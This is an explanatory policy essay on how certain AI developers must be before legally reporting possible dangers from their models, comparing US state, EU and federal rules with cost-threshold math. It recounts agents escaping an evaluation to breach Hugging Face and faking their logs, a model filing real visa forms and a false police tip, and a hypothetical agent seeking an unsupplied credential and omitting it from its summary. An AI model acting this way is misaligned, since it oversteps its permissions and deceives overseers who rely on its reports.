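# When uncertain evidence about an AI model should trigger a mandatory safety report

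## What has to be decided, and why the evidence is uncertain

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. While testing and running these models, their staff find signs of possible danger. Most of these are signals, meaning observations that make a danger more likely without proving it exists. For example, a model might partly pass a test of its ability to attack computer networks, or an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) might do something nobody asked for.

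A mandatory safety report is a notice that a developer must by law send to a public authority about a possible danger from an AI model. Lawmakers or regulators have to decide how strong the evidence must be before that duty applies. If developers must report only proven dangers, officials will mostly learn of them after the damage is done, but if developers must report every anomaly, officials will get more reports than they can read.

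### What developers test and record

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testers usually run the same task many times, because a model may approach it differently each time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a typical evaluation. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute explained that nobody was defending the network and the model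 wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether it could break into a well-defended system.

Testing continues after release, and some models are never released. Developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Each task produces an agent transcript, a record of what the agent wrote, which tools it used and what it did. There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so developers screen them with software, but the screening has gaps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on the evaluations that led to its worst known incident. In a similar but smaller lapse, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer's *The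 Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) notes that the company did not detect it until late September.

Security staff also keep records of who logged in to which machine and what data left it. These records matter most for the servers that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer or any monitoring the developer had set up. In voluntary guidance published in October 2026, three US agencies asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to reconstruct what an AI agent did when something goes wrong.

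### What a safety report is for

People in the field use "incident reporting" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include the three companies above, distinguishes it from information sharing, which is continuous, mutual and mostly voluntary, and from incident response, which means containing the problem. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice from the company to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories to one set of commitments must report, including a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and the fixes. Much of this requires a finished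 investigation, so a developer with only a signal could provide the timeline and perhaps little else.

One reason for a government to require such reports is to warn others. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. An authority that already had OpenAI's earlier observations of agents reaching the internet without permission might have made that connection sooner, though nothing in those observations pointed to Hugging Face in particular.

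A report also lets officials intervene. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a report about new cyber or biological capabilities, after which government security experts could propose further tests or other measures. This works only if the recipient can keep the report confidential, understand it and act on it. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients than a single general office.

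One strange event is easy to dismiss, but Hoefer argues that officials can use a collection of them to see which safeguards fail repeatedly and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm.

Another possible aim is holding companies to account, but this is hard to combine with learning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems rarely pursue both, since people who expect a fine are slow to volunteer what they know. When the evidence is uncertain, there may be nothing to hold anyone to account for, so the case for reporting a mere signal has to rest on warning, intervention and learning.

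Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies know much more about their models than governments do, and that reports exist to narrow that gap. A rule that requires a developer to establish what an event means before reporting it therefore gets the order backwards, because finding out often takes the information that the report would provide. This seems right, but it shows only that the threshold for reporting should be below certainty, not how far below.

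Developers also publish documents about danger on their own schedule, for different purposes. A system card, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, describes the tests a developer ran on one model before releasing it. A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models together, along with its protections. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, with an appendix on the security of its model weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports an interval of three to six months between editions. Before publication, Anthropic removes passages that could help someone misuse a model or that would reveal commercial secrets.

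Neither document is much use as a warning. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, so there would be no release and no accompanying system card. A summary may also reduce a warning sign to a single adjective. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incident disclosures. An official who might have to act would also want to know which agent did what, to whose systems, and whether it has stopped.

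### Three invented examples

The three cases below are invented, but a developer could find something like each of them during ordinary work.

**Example A.** A model completes 3 of 10 runs of a dangerous multi-step task, while its predecessor completed none. The developer's rules set the danger threshold at 50%.

One innocent explanation is luck, since a model that seldom succeeds will sometimes do so three times in ten. The task may also contain a shortcut that the designers missed, which let the model complete it without the skill the test was meant to measure. Models often take such shortcuts. Arnold and Llerena recount a case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which a model asked to update a web app made a fake version and took a screenshot of that. It is also possible that the success was real but that the model would fail against a defended target.

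The results may also understate the risk. The model's true success rate may already be at the line, and these ten runs may have fallen short of it by chance. The model may also do better with more computing time, as Mythos Preview did in the British test, where results were still improving when the budget ran out. And the rise from no successes to three may be the start of rapid improvement.

**Example B.** A developer's engineers use an AI agent for their own work. During a task, the agent searches for a credential (a password or access key) that nobody gave it, and it doesn't mention the search in its summary of the task.

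The engineer may have forgotten to supply a key that the task needed. In that case, the agent may have looked in the usual places, found nothing and carried on, leaving the search out because a short summary of a long job omits dead ends. Or the agent may have been seeking access that it had reason to think it should not have, and left the search out because a reader would have objected. The transcript could look the same in either case. Arnold and Llerena encounter the same difficulty in the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents can be described as deceiving their developer or as using every available means to solve their task. The public accounts available in July did not settle whether the agents tried to hide anything.

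An agent can also do damage without deceiving anyone, so finding that an agent was not dishonest would not make Example B harmless. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026.

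**Example C.** A contractor's account was active for 40 minutes on a server that holds model weights. The logs of outbound traffic for those 40 minutes are missing.

The contractor's maintenance work may have switched the logs off as a side effect, or the logging system may have failed on its own. The gap in the logs could also mean that the contractor, or a thief with the contractor's password, used the account to copy the weights and then deleted the record. The missing log entries would have been the best evidence for telling whether the weights were copied.

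### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether a signal requires a report can make two mistakes. A false alarm is a report about a signal that turns out to show no danger. A miss is a real danger that went unreported, either because its signal fell below the reporting threshold or because nobody examined it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both at once. The developer bears much of the burden of a false alarm, in staff time, legal fees and embarrassment, while a miss can harm people outside the company. A developer left to choose will probably report less often than those people would like, which is a reason to make reporting a legal duty.

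False alarms can also cause misses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. It would leave most anomalies, near-misses and "concerning signals" to voluntary channels. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes that developers explain in writing, before deployment, why a system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, and notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakens a claim in that document. All three invented examples could require a report under this rule, while quite possibly none would under the Forum's approach.

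Part of the disagreement is about the base rate, which is the share of signals of a given kind that turn out to be dangerous. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a developer reviews 200 past gaps in its server logs and finds that a thief caused one of them. The starting estimate that a thief caused a new gap is one in 200, even if theft would explain the gap well. The details of the case then adjust that estimate. In Example C they raise it, because the gap covers exactly the minutes when the account was active on a server worth stealing from.

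A company may well have hundreds of past log failures to count. There are far fewer recorded cases of agents leaving things out of their summaries, and those come from weaker models that may have behaved differently. Reports would help supply the missing base rates, but until there are enough of them, anyone setting a threshold for reporting is partly guessing.

A problem can become a breach while people wait for the facts, as the Hugging Face case shows. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, responders traced it to agents using the message board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The people who led the response to a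 related outage on July 5 did not know what the other team had seen, and evaluations resumed. On July 11, two weeks after the alert, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI has since written, with hindsight, that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. This alert is famous because of what followed it, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts came to nothing. Still, OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the work could continue while they were in doubt. A pause is internal and easy to undo, so the same rule may not suit a report to a government, but the change shows that one developer considered it too risky to wait for certainty.

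The examples also differ in what investigators can learn by waiting. In Example A the developer can run the test another hundred times and soon have a much better estimate. The model may change in the meantime, though. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the British simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, although some of that rise could be luck with so few attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version also went out to partners. In Example B the developer can search old transcripts for similar behaviour, which takes longer and may turn up nothing conclusive. In Example C investigators can question the contractor and look for traces on other machines, but they may never recover the missing logs. If somebody did take the weights, they can use them during the investigation.

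## Which events current laws and bills make reportable

A reporting rule has to specify which events count and how sure the developer must be that one happened. It can be broad on one and strict on the other. For example, it might cover every odd event but require a report only once the developer has proved that one happened, or it might require a report on a bare suspicion, but only of mass casualties.

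As of early December 2026, California's and the European Union's rules are in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has enacted a law with the same list of events. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. The White House has demanded disclosure without naming a law that requires it.

### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that few companies can afford. The act, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

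- Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

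A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

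Because of the injury requirement, a developer that knows someone has stolen its best model's weights does not have to file an incident report with California if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. The act shortens the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this provision covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not apply to such a theft.

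The emergence of a new capability is not one of the four reportable events either. Yet in the act's opening findings, the legislature justifies prompt reports by saying they let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public.

Deception is therefore the only event that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed, and only if several conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in and found each one open to dispute, especially whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Doubts compound when a rule requires several conditions at once. Suppose a company lawyer thinks that each of three disputed conditions is 70% likely to hold, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Real conditions overlap, so the true figure would probably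 be higher, but a developer still has more room to decide against reporting than it would under any one condition alone.

State officials read the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Since the deputy director said that a real attack on another company fell below the threshold, a developer with a milder event can reasonably conclude that state officials do not expect a report.

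The test exemption covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, so Arnold and Llerena doubt that the exemption would apply to deception that occurred during it. The exemption also applies only to the deception clause. If a model escaped control during a test and injured someone, the developer would still have to report it.

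The developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. That word is the act's only indication of how certain the developer must be, and the act doesn't define it or provide for suspected incidents. In ordinary English, people discover things that exist, so a developer that merely suspects an incident can say that it has not discovered one. A prosecutor could answer that a company with overwhelming evidence has discovered the incident whether or not it admits it.

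Changing which incidents SB 53 makes reportable would probably take a new statute. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Starting by January 1, 2027, a state department must make yearly recommendations about the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. The act does not require the same review for the list of incidents.

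### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, when an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the version the governor had signed in December and replaced it with a new article. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought the act closer to California's law, including in some key definitions. Arnold and Llerena describe the definition of a critical safety incident as identical in California, New York and Illinois, which would mean that all three include the test exemption.

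New York differs on how sure the developer must be. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72-hour clock starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. On a natural reading, a company can't put off the duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The duty exists once its engineers know facts from which a reasonable person would infer an incident, even if nobody at the company has inferred one.

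The belief must still be about an event on the list, though. A New York developer that is certain someone has stolen its weights has nothing to report under this clause until someone is hurt. Lowering the certainty standard therefore doesn't help with stolen weights or new capabilities, because the rule doesn't cover them.

New York may be able to add new kinds of reportable incident more easily than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California relies on recommendations to the legislature, while New York gives a regulator the power to make rules. The regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Wiley Rein's summary lists "additional reporting or publication requirements" among the rules it may issue. It is not obvious whether those requirements could cover new kinds of incident.

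Illinois's SB 315 makes the same four events reportable, so it also doesn't cover stolen weights or new capabilities, whatever degree of certainty it requires.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act also bases reporting on harm, but it covers much smaller harms, including a single death or serious damage far below California's billion dollars. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These duties began in August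 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how certain a developer must be before reporting an incident. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show they comply with the act, does. Under Commitment 9, signatories commit to reporting when they establish or reasonably suspect that their model led to a serious incident. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of model weights out of the company, so an incident can be reportable even if no one is injured.

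The Code describes suspicion about what caused an event, for example when a hospital's systems have gone down and the developer suspects that its model was responsible. This description fits less well when the developer doesn't know whether anything happened, as with a gap in the logs. A cautious signatory would probably treat the two cases alike, but the wording does not clearly require that.

In GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, although California placed the incident below its threshold. A company may notify out of caution, so this doesn't prove that EU law required it. Kara also finds gaps in the European rules, which don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. His first two recommendations are to extend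 mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### The bills before Congress

The broadest list of events is in a draft from Representative Nathaniel Moran, dated June 23, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, who would first have to decide which models and developers the law covers. The events include:

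- behaviour showing that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems or privileges;
- unauthorized access to model weights, credible attempts to steal them, and evidence that someone has copied them;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
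- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that this has serious security implications.

These events would be reportable even if they caused no harm. A developer would have to report when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that such an event has occurred. That resembles New York's standard, but a company might argue that someone at the company must actually hold the belief, whereas in New York facts that support the belief are enough.

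The draft also lowers the bar in how it describes the events, with phrases such as "capabilities that could materially enable" and "behavior suggesting". A developer would therefore have to report if it believed that a model had behaved in a way that suggests it is stealing its own weights, even if the developer didn't believe the theft was happening. In effect, the reportable event is the signal, and a developer can usually be quite sure that it has seen one. In drafting a rule about uncertain evidence, I would put more weight on this choice than on the verb that describes the developer's state of mind.

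The draft's test exemption has three conditions. The behaviour must have arisen solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production deployment, and the behaviour must not be "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition greatly narrows the exemption, because developers run such tests mainly to learn how a model will behave in deployment. The more realistic the test, the harder it is to claim the exemption. The exemption also applies only to the clause on evasion and deception, so a capability that appears in a test is treated the same as one that appears elsewhere.

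The draft also covers near misses, but only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as luck or an incompetent user. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the developer's barrier stops it, the near-miss clause doesn't apply, though the clause on evasion might.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version of July 22, stays closer to California's list but removes the injury requirements. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model are each reportable on their own. The deception clause and its test exemption are almost word for word the same as California's. The bill uses New York's standard of certainty, which is facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. It does not define "loss of control", and this omission matters more than in California, where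 an injury must accompany the loss of control.

Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July version. Anyone relying on the July wording may need to compare it with the new text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised act as one of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Those evaluators would see a result like Example A's without waiting for a report, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues.

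### What the White House has demanded

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unauthorized actions by its models, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional".

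*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the statement in full. The statement does not define an incident, set a standard of certainty, or name a statute or penalty. A week later, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems.

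The demand therefore doesn't appear to be legally binding. A company might still find it unwise to refuse, since the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who represents a regulator, and Michael, who represents a large customer. The companies have agreed to at least one later request, to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

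### The three examples under each rule

In Example A, a model completed 3 of 10 runs of a dangerous task. In Example B, an agent searched for a credential and left the search out of its summary. In Example C, a contractor had a session on a weights server whose traffic logs are missing.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident reports | In force | Not reportable | Arguable, probably not | Not reportable |
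| New York RAISE Act, incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not reportable | Arguable, probably not | Not reportable |
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports | Enacted | Not reportable | Arguable, probably not | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June draft | Proposed | Arguable | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable |
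| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposed; since revised | Not reportable | Arguable, probably not | Arguable |
| White House demand | Announced; no statute named | Not reportable | Arguable | Arguable |

Example A is arguably reportable only under the June draft, and only if the task concerns cyberattacks or weapons. The draft doesn't use the developer's own danger threshold of 50%. It covers capabilities that "could" materially help an attacker, and an attacker who can retry may need only one success. The developer could answer that nobody was defending the test network, so three successes don't show a serious risk to national security or public safety. Commerce Department guidelines might settle such cases in advance, since the draft requires regulations to describe the reportable categories clearly.

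In Example B, the agent was doing ordinary work, so no test exemption applies. Under the three state laws, the episode would be reportable only if the developer treated an omission from a summary as a deceptive technique, concluded that the agent meant to subvert controls or monitoring, and found that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Given California's decision on the Hugging Face break-in, a single search does not seem enough to meet the last condition. New York's lower standard of certainty makes little difference, because the developer already knows what the agent did and is unsure only how to interpret it.

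FRONTIER adds loss of control, but an agent that finishes its task and stops is a weak example of that. The June draft has a simpler test, which is whether the agent was trying to gain unauthorized access to a system or privilege. Searching for a key that nobody supplied appears to meet that test, unless the engineer's instructions allowed the agent to find its own. EU law does not cover the case because no harm followed. The White House does not define "incidents", so the term may or may not include it.

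Example C falls outside the state laws even if the developer later proves that the contractor copied the weights. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have to decide whether missing logs give it reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach, and whether the Code covers doubt about the breach itself. It is similarly unclear whether the White House demand applies, since a gap in the logs may not be an incident.

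Under FRONTIER, unauthorized access to the weights is enough to require a report, whether or not anyone copied them, so the developer can start by checking whether the contractor had permission to use that server and open those files. If not, the developer probably has to report, and the missing logs matter much less. If the contractor did have permission, the developer needs some other reason to believe that a thief was using the account or that the weights were taken off-site. The June draft is similar, but it also covers "evidence" of copying, and lawyers could disagree about whether an absence of records is evidence. This is a good reason for rules to cover unauthorized access as well as theft, since permission records can often establish unauthorized access but often aren't enough to establish theft.

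### Summaries of risks from internal use

California may still learn about Example A in another way. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. They must send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes this requirement.

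These summaries do not depend on an incident or on any degree of certainty. If Example A's developer uses the model internally and counts the test result in its risk assessment, the summary should reflect that result. Example B could also appear in a summary, because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Example C is less likely to appear, because it concerns an outsider's access and not the company's use of the model.

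However, the summary might tell officials very little. A developer whose danger threshold is 50% could accurately write that the model stayed below it, without mentioning the three successes or that the previous model had none. The result could also be almost three months old when officials receive it. And because the duty covers only existing assessments, it would not require the developer to report a test that it never counted as part of one.

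New York will require the same quarterly summaries from January, and the July version of FRONTIER would require them nationally. California's act expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employee reports with the federal government, but that permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. According to Wiley Rein, New York's new office may share both incident reports and the summaries with other government agencies. A biosecurity or cybersecurity agency able to judge a result like Example A's may therefore be more likely to learn of it from New York than from California.

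## Choosing the probability at which to report

None of the laws and bills above expresses its required level of certainty as a number. One way to choose a number is to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a miss.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a signal reflects a real danger. A false alarm causes a loss C, counting both the developer's expenses and the time officials spend reading the report. A report about a real danger has a net benefit B, the harm it prevents minus the cost of making it. A developer that doesn't report avoids the loss C but also forgoes the benefit B.

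Across many signals with the same p, reports save B in a share p of cases and waste C in the rest. On average, reporting is better than silence when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The right-hand side equals C − p × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B).

Medicine has a version of this formula for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and rank it among the most important advances in medical decision-making. They say few clinicians use it, partly because its thresholds look implausibly different from the ones doctors follow in practice.

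The thresholds for AI reports may also look strangely low. Suppose a false alarm costs $200,000 and a report on a real danger saves $20 million. The threshold is 200,000 / 20,200,000, or about 1%, so the developer should report even a signal that is 98% likely to be harmless. These amounts are invented, and the table shows how the threshold changes with them.

| Cost of a false alarm (C) | Saving from a report on a real danger (B) | Report when p is above |
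|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2 million | 9.1% |
| $200,000 | $20 million | 1.0% |
| $200,000 | $200 million | 0.1% |
| $20,000 | $20 million | 0.1% |
| $2 million | $20 million | 9.1% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. Reducing the burden of reporting tenfold lowers the threshold about as much as a tenfold increase in the danger would, so a government that wants to hear about weaker signals can start by shortening the reporting form.

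B is usually much smaller than the harm from the catastrophe people have in mind, because the danger may not lead to harm, and a report may not prevent the harm if it does. Suppose that one theft of model weights in ten leads to an attack that does $1 billion in damage, and that an early report would prevent one such attack in five. Then B is $1 billion × 10% × 20%, or $20 million. A developer that puts the chance of a theft at 5% should report, because its estimate is well above the 1% threshold.

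An analyst can easily count the same uncertainty twice here. The $20 million figure for B already allows for most thefts leading to no attack, so p should be the chance of theft. If the analyst instead sets p to the chance of an attack, which is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and leaves B at $20 million, the signal wrongly falls below the threshold. When p is the chance of an attack, B should rise to $200 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%, and the answer is again to report. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of the same mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent.

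The formula compares reporting now with never reporting. If an easy test tomorrow could resolve the uncertainty, waiting a day might be better than either.

### Whose savings count

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction, derives the same threshold and notes that the ratio of harms is typically subjective and varies from one clinician or patient to another. For AI reports, the developer weighs these harms differently from everyone else.

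Most of the $20 million in the example goes to people outside the company. Suppose the developer's own share is 1%, or $200,000, perhaps because it would lose some customers after an attack. For the developer, B then equals C and the threshold is 50%. A developer that reasons correctly about its own interests will not report any signal between 1% and 50%, including many that society would want reported. Honesty and better testing can't close that gap, which is the main reason for the law to set the threshold.

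The developer also counts C differently. Bad publicity hurts the company, but competitors gain some of what it loses. Outsiders may learn something even from a false alarm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists continuous learning as a benefit of reporting systems, but a developer has little reason to include that benefit in its calculation.

Fines can bring the developer's threshold closer to society's. New York's amended RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a fine applies only when an unreported danger turns out to be real, and that the authorities always find out. A $1 million fine would raise the developer's B to $1.2 million and lower its threshold from 50% to about 14%. A $3 million fine would lower it to about 6%, still well above society's 1%.

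A fine for failing to report the signal, whether or not the danger was real, is a much stronger deterrent. If inspectors discover one unreported signal in five, a $1 million fine costs the developer an average of $200,000 per unreported signal. That equals the cost of a false alarm, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent even when it is nearly sure that the signal is harmless. New York's law may not work this way. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report "any critical safety incident", so a developer whose reasonable belief that an incident had occurred turned out to be false could argue that there was no incident to report.

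### Updating the probability

The value of p in the formula should combine the base rate with the details of the case. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of one in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

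Suppose one in 1,000 signals of some kind turns out to be dangerous. Investigators then find a detail that appears in 50% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. The new odds of danger are 50 to 999, so the probability is 50 / (50 + 999), or about 4.8%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 such signals, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless. The detail appears in 50 of the dangerous ones and 999 of the harmless ones, so 50 of the 1,049 signals that have it are dangerous.

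In this example, the 4.8% probability of danger is far from proof, but it should still trigger a report because it is almost five times the 1% threshold. Someone who ignored the base rate might wrongly put the probability at 98%, because the evidence is 50 times more probable under danger.

Combining the two formulas gives a single test, under which a report is warranted when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio exceed C / B. With prior odds of 1 to 999 and C / B equal to 1/100, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough. The test also helps identify the source of a disagreement. Two engineers may agree about a transcript but assume different base rates, or they may agree on the probability but differ about how bad a false alarm is.

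A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it is independent of the first. If a single software fault explains both a missing log and a missing alert, the missing alert adds little evidence of an intruder.

### Triggers that laws use or could use

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what is too fast and a police officer only has to measure. A ban on driving "unreasonably fast" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather. Rules are easy to apply but give bad results in cases that nobody foresaw. A court applying a standard can take those cases into account, but people have to guess beforehand what it will decide.

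Most of California's list requires proof of harm. This requirement is close to a rule and keeps reports few and disputes short, but it delays the report until much of the harm that B measures has already happened. Sometimes the developer never learns of the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can see its model helping someone with a weapon, or see its weights leave the company, without seeing what follows. The paper would require a report before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. By the expected-cost rule, requiring that harm be likely is too strict, since a 1% chance can justify a report.

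In an earlier text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate defined a safety incident as one providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which required proof of increased risk but not of harm itself. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Under that wording, a developer that knew of a theft might have had to report it before anyone was hurt, but one that only suspected a theft could still have argued that its evidence did not demonstrate an increased risk.

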